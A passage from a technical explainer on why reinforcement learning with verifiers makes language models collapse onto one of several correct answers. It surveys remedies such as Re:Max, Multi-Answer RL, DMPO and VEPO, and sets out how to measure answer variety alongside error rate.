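Here $v$ is 1 if the answer is acceptable and 0 if it isn't, and $t$ is a small score for taste that is at most $c$. With $M = 1$, $c = 0.05$ and a penalty weight of 0.1, the reward changes the odds between two acceptable answers by a factor of at most about 1.6, and raises the odds of any acceptable answer over an unacceptable one by a factor of at least 13,000. If every prompt has a known list of right and wrong answers, this reward also passes both Ties checks.

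A reward like this depends heavily on the verifier being correct. If the verifier wrongly rejects "Peru", training nearly eliminates a correct answer, even if most annotators liked it. If it wrongly accepts "Colombia", the taste score is too small to push that answer back down. A developer can check country names against a list. For poems, $v$ might cover only the stated requirements, and for recommendations it might come from annotators' response sets, with a threshold chosen by the developer. $v$ can check only the facts in an answer about whether it is wrong to eat meat.

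## Training and checking a model that varies only where it should

Suppose a developer has a perfect verifier and drops the small score for taste, so every acceptable answer scores 1 and every other answer scores 0. The formula for the best policy then keeps the odds between two acceptable answers the same as before training. In practice, though, training often produces a model that gives one of the acceptable answers nearly every time.

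### How an early lead grows

Training methods for verifiable rewards sample several answers from the current policy, check them, and make the ones that beat the average more likely. In the simplest version, the raw score $z_i$ behind each answer's probability changes by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\pi_i$ is the answer's current probability, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Suppose A and B are both right, the policy gives A 30% of the time and B 10%, and all its other answers are wrong. The average reward is 0.4. With a step size of 1, A's raw score rises by 0.18 and B's by only 0.06, because A came up more often. The odds of A over B go from 3 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1, and the next update starts from the bigger lead.

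Rare answers also stop turning up in the policy's samples, and training can't reward an answer that isn't sampled. In a batch of 16 samples, an answer with a probability of 1% has about a 15% chance of appearing, and one with a probability of 0.1% has less than a 2% chance.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, show that in an idealised model this loop ends with a single winner, even though the reward has no preference among correct answers. They also built a benchmark, ModeBench, to measure the effect.

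### Counting right answers in ModeBench

In one ModeBench prompt, the task is to give each of six points one of three colours so that points joined by a line differ. Three points are already coloured, and the other three can be coloured in exactly four ways: 1-1-3, 1-3-1, 3-1-3 or 3-3-1. A program checks each answer and records which of the four it is.

Let $q_c$ be the share of a model's correct answers that give colouring $c$. The chance that two correct answers differ is $1 - \sum_c q_c^2$, and the effective number of answers is

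$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_c q_c^2}$$

| Shares of the four colourings | Chance that two correct answers differ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.27 | 1.4 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, for example, the squares add up to 0.7225 + 3 × 0.0025 = 0.73, and 1 divided by 0.73 is about 1.4. The calculation excludes wrong answers, so a model doesn't look more varied just because it is right more often.

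ModeBench has four other kinds of problem: reaching a target number with given numbers, writing a short Python function, choosing steps to solve an equation, and picking ingredients under dietary limits. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on each kind with three common reinforcement learning methods. Variety among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The model solved 73 of 128 new Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterward.

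Large commercial models were accurate but repetitive. On the first three difficulty levels, the leading models got 99.1% of problems right, but two of their correct answers to the same problem differed only 23% of the time. On 128 of the harder colouring problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in all 1,024 attempts, but its eight attempts at each problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. More attempts added little variety. The Python problems have several hundred solutions on average, and 512 attempts at each found only one to four of them.

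### Practising each discovered answer equally

The remedy from d'Aliberti and colleagues, called Re:Max when they add it to a training method named MaxRL, breaks the loop by storing answers. The first time the model finds a new correct solution to a training prompt, the program saves one example of it. Training then continues on fresh samples as before, and also regularly practises the saved examples with the loss

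$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{c \in B} \frac{\ln \pi(e_c)}{|e_c|}$$

where $B$ is the set of saved solutions, $e_c$ is the example of solution $c$ and $|e_c|$ is its length in tokens. Suppose sampling has produced one colouring 900 times and another twice. Ordinary replay would practise the first 450 times as often, while Re:Max practises both equally.

On the easiest level, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Re:Max raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 90% relative to a standard method, and the effective number of answers was 1.9 times as high. Other methods for preserving variety did well on individual kinds of problem but not on all five. On graph colouring, practising equally on each solution the model had found recovered about 0.6 more solutions per prompt than practising in proportion to how often the model had found each one.

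The variety was also useful. The researchers took eight answers from each model and then ruled out an option, such as an ingredient or a colour. Models trained with replay more often had an answer among the eight that still worked.

Re:Max requires an extra training update on up to 16 saved examples for each prompt it revisits, and it can only preserve solutions that sampling finds. The researchers also tried the familiar penalty for moving away from the starting model. On average, the penalty lowered accuracy more than Re:Max did for the same variety, but it did better on the Python and ingredient problems, where the starting model already gave a broad range of answers. They trained models of at most 3 billion parameters, so it's unknown how well replay would work on models the size of GPT-5.6 Sol.

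### Training a model to give a set

A model can also give several answers in one reply. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do this with a method called Multi-Answer RL. The model reasons once, writes $K$ different answers, and earns a point for each one in the acceptable set. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers and compared it with three samples from the same model trained to give one answer.

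| Task | Training | Correct answers per set | First answer correct | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | One answer | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Medical diagnosis | Set of three | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| Questions with missing evidence | One answer | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
| Questions with missing evidence | Set of three | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| Programming | One answer | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
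| Programming | Set of three | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

(For the model trained on one answer, "first" means one of its three samples, picked at random.)

The sets contained more correct answers and used about half the tokens or fewer. On medical diagnosis, though, the first answer was right less often, which matters if a user reads only that one. Training may not be the main cause, because when Puri and colleagues asked the single-answer model for three diagnoses, its first answer was also right 42% of the time. On programming, the first answer improved a lot.

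The gains in variety for programming look larger than they are, because Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their syntax trees differ. By that measure, nearly all the sets had three different programs. In one example, the task is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the three programs convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in how they store the intermediate steps.

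The scoring rule also doesn't penalize wrong answers in the set. Only one country can be the Spanish-speaking country with the most people, so any set of three different countries contains at least two errors, yet "Mexico, Colombia, Argentina" gets full marks. A second version of the method has the model give a confidence with each answer and subtracts the average squared error from the score. The penalty is 0 if the model gives Mexico 100% and the others 0%, and 0.18 if it gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. This version improved calibration on medical diagnosis, but on the questions with missing evidence the model tended to make its confidences add up to 100% even when all three answers were probably wrong.

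### Matching a target distribution

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trace the problem to the direction in which training measures the difference between the policy and an ideal distribution. Suppose the ideal is to give two right answers equally often, but the policy always gives the first. Reverse KL divergence, which standard methods implicitly minimise, is then ln 2, or about 0.69. Forward KL is infinite, because the policy never gives an answer that should appear half the time.

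This explanation fits some tasks better than others. Reverse KL is also lowest when the policy matches the ideal exactly, so by itself it doesn't favor giving one right answer over two. Li and colleagues argue that without a term for variety, the ideal shrinks to the answer with the highest reward. That happens in route planning, where one route is usually the shortest. When every correct answer earns a reward of 1, they all tie for the highest, so the growing early lead is a better explanation.

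Their method, DMPO, samples a group of answers and gives each a target share according to its reward:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

With three right answers, one wrong answer and $\alpha = 0.5$, the targets are about 32% for each right answer and 4% for the wrong one. Training penalises the squared difference between these targets and the policy's shares within the group.

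Two details make the method less effective at keeping answers equally probable. It assigns targets to individual samples, so if three of four samples are the same colouring, that colouring gets three quarters of the target. It also calculates the policy's shares from the average log probability per token. If one 20-token answer is 100 times as probable as another, their calculated shares are 56% and 44%, so the penalty barely reflects the imbalance.

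DMPO finds better solutions than GRPO, the standard method it extends. On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, its solution quality was 43.9% against GRPO's 40.1%, and on a version with images it was 43.1% against 38.4%. It also gained about 2% on mathematics. These figures measure solution quality, so they are only indirect evidence that the model gives a wider range of solutions.

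### Seeking variety only among correct answers

Developers often try to prevent collapse by rewarding entropy, the overall spread of the policy, but this can reward variety in mistakes. A model that is always right and spreads its answers evenly over eight correct ones has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.08. A model that gives the same correct answer half the time and spreads the other half evenly over 16 wrong ones has the same entropy.

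Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate the two cases by splitting the entropy according to the verifier's verdict:

$$H = H(R) + p_{+}H_{\text{correct}} + p_{-}H_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the chances of a correct and a wrong answer, and $H(R)$ is the uncertainty about which it will be. For the first model, all 2.08 comes from the correct answers. For the second, 0.69 comes from $H(R)$, 1.39 from the wrong answers and nothing from the correct ones.

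This split is a diagnostic and doesn't change the training. Yu and colleagues used it to compare six training methods on mathematics problems. Nearly all the trained models they could measure kept between 84% and 96% of the effective number of solution strategies, and the best kept 99.9%. These losses are much smaller than the worst in ModeBench. Yu and colleagues trained once through 8,000 problems, while d'Aliberti and colleagues went through 384 problems eight times, which may partly explain the difference. The models that kept more strategies also tended to solve more problems in 64 attempts, but this link is tentative because there was only one training run per method and at most six methods at each size.

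*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) turns the same idea into a training method, VEPO. VEPO adds to GRPO a reward for spread among the answers that the verifier accepts. A correct answer that the model rarely gives therefore earns extra reward, but an unusual wrong answer does not.

### Without a verifier

Most of these methods need something that poems and moral advice don't have.

| Method | What it needs | Creative and moral prompts |
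|---|---|---|
| Re:Max | A program that checks answers and identifies which solution each one is | Doesn't carry over |
| Multi-Answer RL | A list of acceptable answers, or tests that they must pass | Doesn't carry over |
| DMPO | A score for each answer | Possible with a reward model, including its biases |
| VEPO | A program that checks answers | Doesn't carry over |
| TMS | Saved copies of the model from earlier in training | Possible, but nothing removes bad answers |

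If a verifier checked only a poem's stated requirements, a dull poem that met them would get the same reward as a lovely one, and Re:Max would still require a way to tell when two poems are different. With DMPO and a reward model, any response the reward model overrates gets too large a target share.

In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning on one reference answer per prompt. For their method, the last in the table, they save ten copies of the model during an ordinary run, have each copy answer the training prompts, and then train a fresh model on a mixture of one quarter reference answers and three quarters answers from the copies. On mathematics problems, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the entropy of the model's answers from 2.45 to 0.85, while TMS left it at 1.28.

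That drop is weaker evidence of lost variety than it seems. Each problem has one right answer, and the starting model was right only 48% of the time, so much of its spread consisted of mistakes. A better measure is the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 66% and TMS 74%, with nearly the same accuracy on a single attempt. But TMS doesn't check the answers from the earlier copies, so on a factual prompt it can teach the new model their errors.

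### Is the sameness real?

A developer who has trained a model for variety needs to check whether it worked, but researchers disagree about how to do that on open prompts. Besides the high similarity scores described earlier, Jiang and colleagues found cases where the similarity is obvious without statistics. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models returned exactly the same nine words when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth. The 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight different models on average.

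The best-known example from Jiang and colleagues is a plot of 1,250 metaphors about time, which appeared to form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. This description is disputed by Schaeffer and colleagues, who relabelled 2,150 metaphors that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models and found a river in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. The data show one dominant idea and many rare ones. This is no less repetitive than two clusters, but it matters for the remedy because the rare ideas already appear, and a better prompt might bring out more of them.

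The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. The 50 most similar answers would all come from one model if every model had its own style, and from about 22 if the models were completely interchangeable. Nobody has measured what 25 different people would produce. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that keep doing it may reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

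Part of the original finding still holds. Pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded the similarity threshold two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas. A revised version of the Hivemind paper is also more cautious, describing the clusters as visible regions of a two-dimensional plot and presenting changes to training as part of a broader solution.

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, count different valid answers instead of using similarity scores. They asked ten models to write about a well-known member of a profession, then counted how many different people the models named who did belong to that profession. Ten samples produced an average of between 1.9 and 4 such names, depending on the model. Together, the models named between 2% and 24% of the people on Wikipedia's list for each profession. The researchers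 also asked the models to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs, but in ten attempts the models kept giving Euclid's.

These counts are easier to interpret than an average similarity, but the low coverage overstates the problem. A prompt about a famous physicist rules out most of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, so many of the missing names may not belong in the acceptable set. Also, 100 samples can't cover more than a tenth of a list of 1,000 people, however varied the model's answers are.

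### How the test changes the verdict

The wording of a prompt affects some measures of variety much more than others. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, a measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. A developer who used only the first measure would report that variety had nearly tripled.

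The choice of which replies to count matters as much. Of the 750 replies in the time metaphor data that Schaeffer and colleagues collected themselves, 132 gave several metaphors and 617 gave one. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 with the 132 included and 1.9 among the 617 alone. The formula also matters. For the 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% colourings, the entropy formula that Schaeffer and colleagues use gives an effective number of 1.8, while the ModeBench formula gives 1.4.

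Asking a model for alternatives recovers answers that ordinary sampling misses. Kirsten and colleagues compared the methods at ten answers each, and every model they tested gave more valid names when asked for alternatives, either in one request or over several turns. Repeated asking can also produce errors. When the researchers kept excluding earlier names, 22% of the rounds added no new valid name, and 71% of the names from one older model, Qwen 2.5, were invalid.

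The same model can look repetitive or varied depending on how many samples are drawn. Suppose a model answers "Mexico" 81% of the time and gives each of the other 19 Spanish-speaking countries 1% of the time. Ten samples will contain about 2.8 different countries on average, or 14% of the 20. A hundred samples will contain about 13, or 65%. The 65% figure reflects the range of answers the model can give, while the 14% figure is closer to what its users see.

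### Two numbers for each model

A developer can deal with most of these problems by fixing the conditions in advance and reporting two separate numbers.

The first is the error rate on prompts with one acceptable answer. The second is coverage on prompts with many. To calculate coverage, the developer samples each prompt $k$ times, counts the different acceptable answers $D$, and divides by the number that an even spread over all $m$ acceptable answers would produce on average:

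$$C = \frac{D}{m\left(1-(1-1/m)^k\right)}$$

Ten samples spread evenly over 20 countries include 8.0 different countries on average. A model that outputs Mexico seven times, Spain twice and Peru once has a coverage of 3 divided by 8.0, or 37%. An answer of Brazil adds nothing to coverage, and the developer should record the mistake separately.

The test could run as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts on the same topics, such as "Which Spanish-speaking country has the most people?" and "Name one Spanish-speaking country", and have people check which answers are acceptable.
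2. Write three neutral wordings of each prompt that don't ask for variety.
3. Sample each wording ten times, in separate conversations, with the settings that users will get.
4. Check every answer against the list, and count different spellings or phrasings of one answer once.
5. Compare both numbers before and after training.

Testing more prompts improves an estimate of the error rate more than sampling each prompt more times, since a model that gets a prompt wrong once will often get it wrong ten times. If a model gets 10 of 200 one-answer prompts wrong with a single try at each, its true error rate is probably between about 3% and 9%.

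The two numbers should stay apart. These three imaginary models have the same average:

| Model | Error rate, one-answer prompts | Coverage, many-answer prompts | Average of accuracy and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats itself | 2% | 22% | 60% |
| Middling at both | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Varies everything | 70% | 90% | 60% |

The first model is reliable on facts but has collapsed on open questions. The third names a wide range of countries when any will do, but names the wrong one seven times in ten when only one is right. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If four fifths of the test prompts had only one acceptable answer each, the three models would score 83%, 60% and 42%, and the collapsed model would look clearly best.

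Nobody can list every acceptable poem. The developer can instead sample ten poems, set aside any that break a stated requirement, and have people count the different kinds among the rest. If the acceptable set is very large, a model that spreads its answers evenly over it would give nearly ten different kinds, so coverage is roughly the number of kinds counted divided by ten. The result depends on which poems people treat as different.

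For moral questions, what the developer should measure depends on the policy. If the policy is to present every reasonable view, the developer should check how well each reply covers the main views. Ten nearly identical replies to "Is it wrong to eat meat?" are a success if each one does so. If the policy is to match a population, the developer should compare how often each view appears across replies with its share in the survey, since an even spread would give the 15% view as often as the 60% one.
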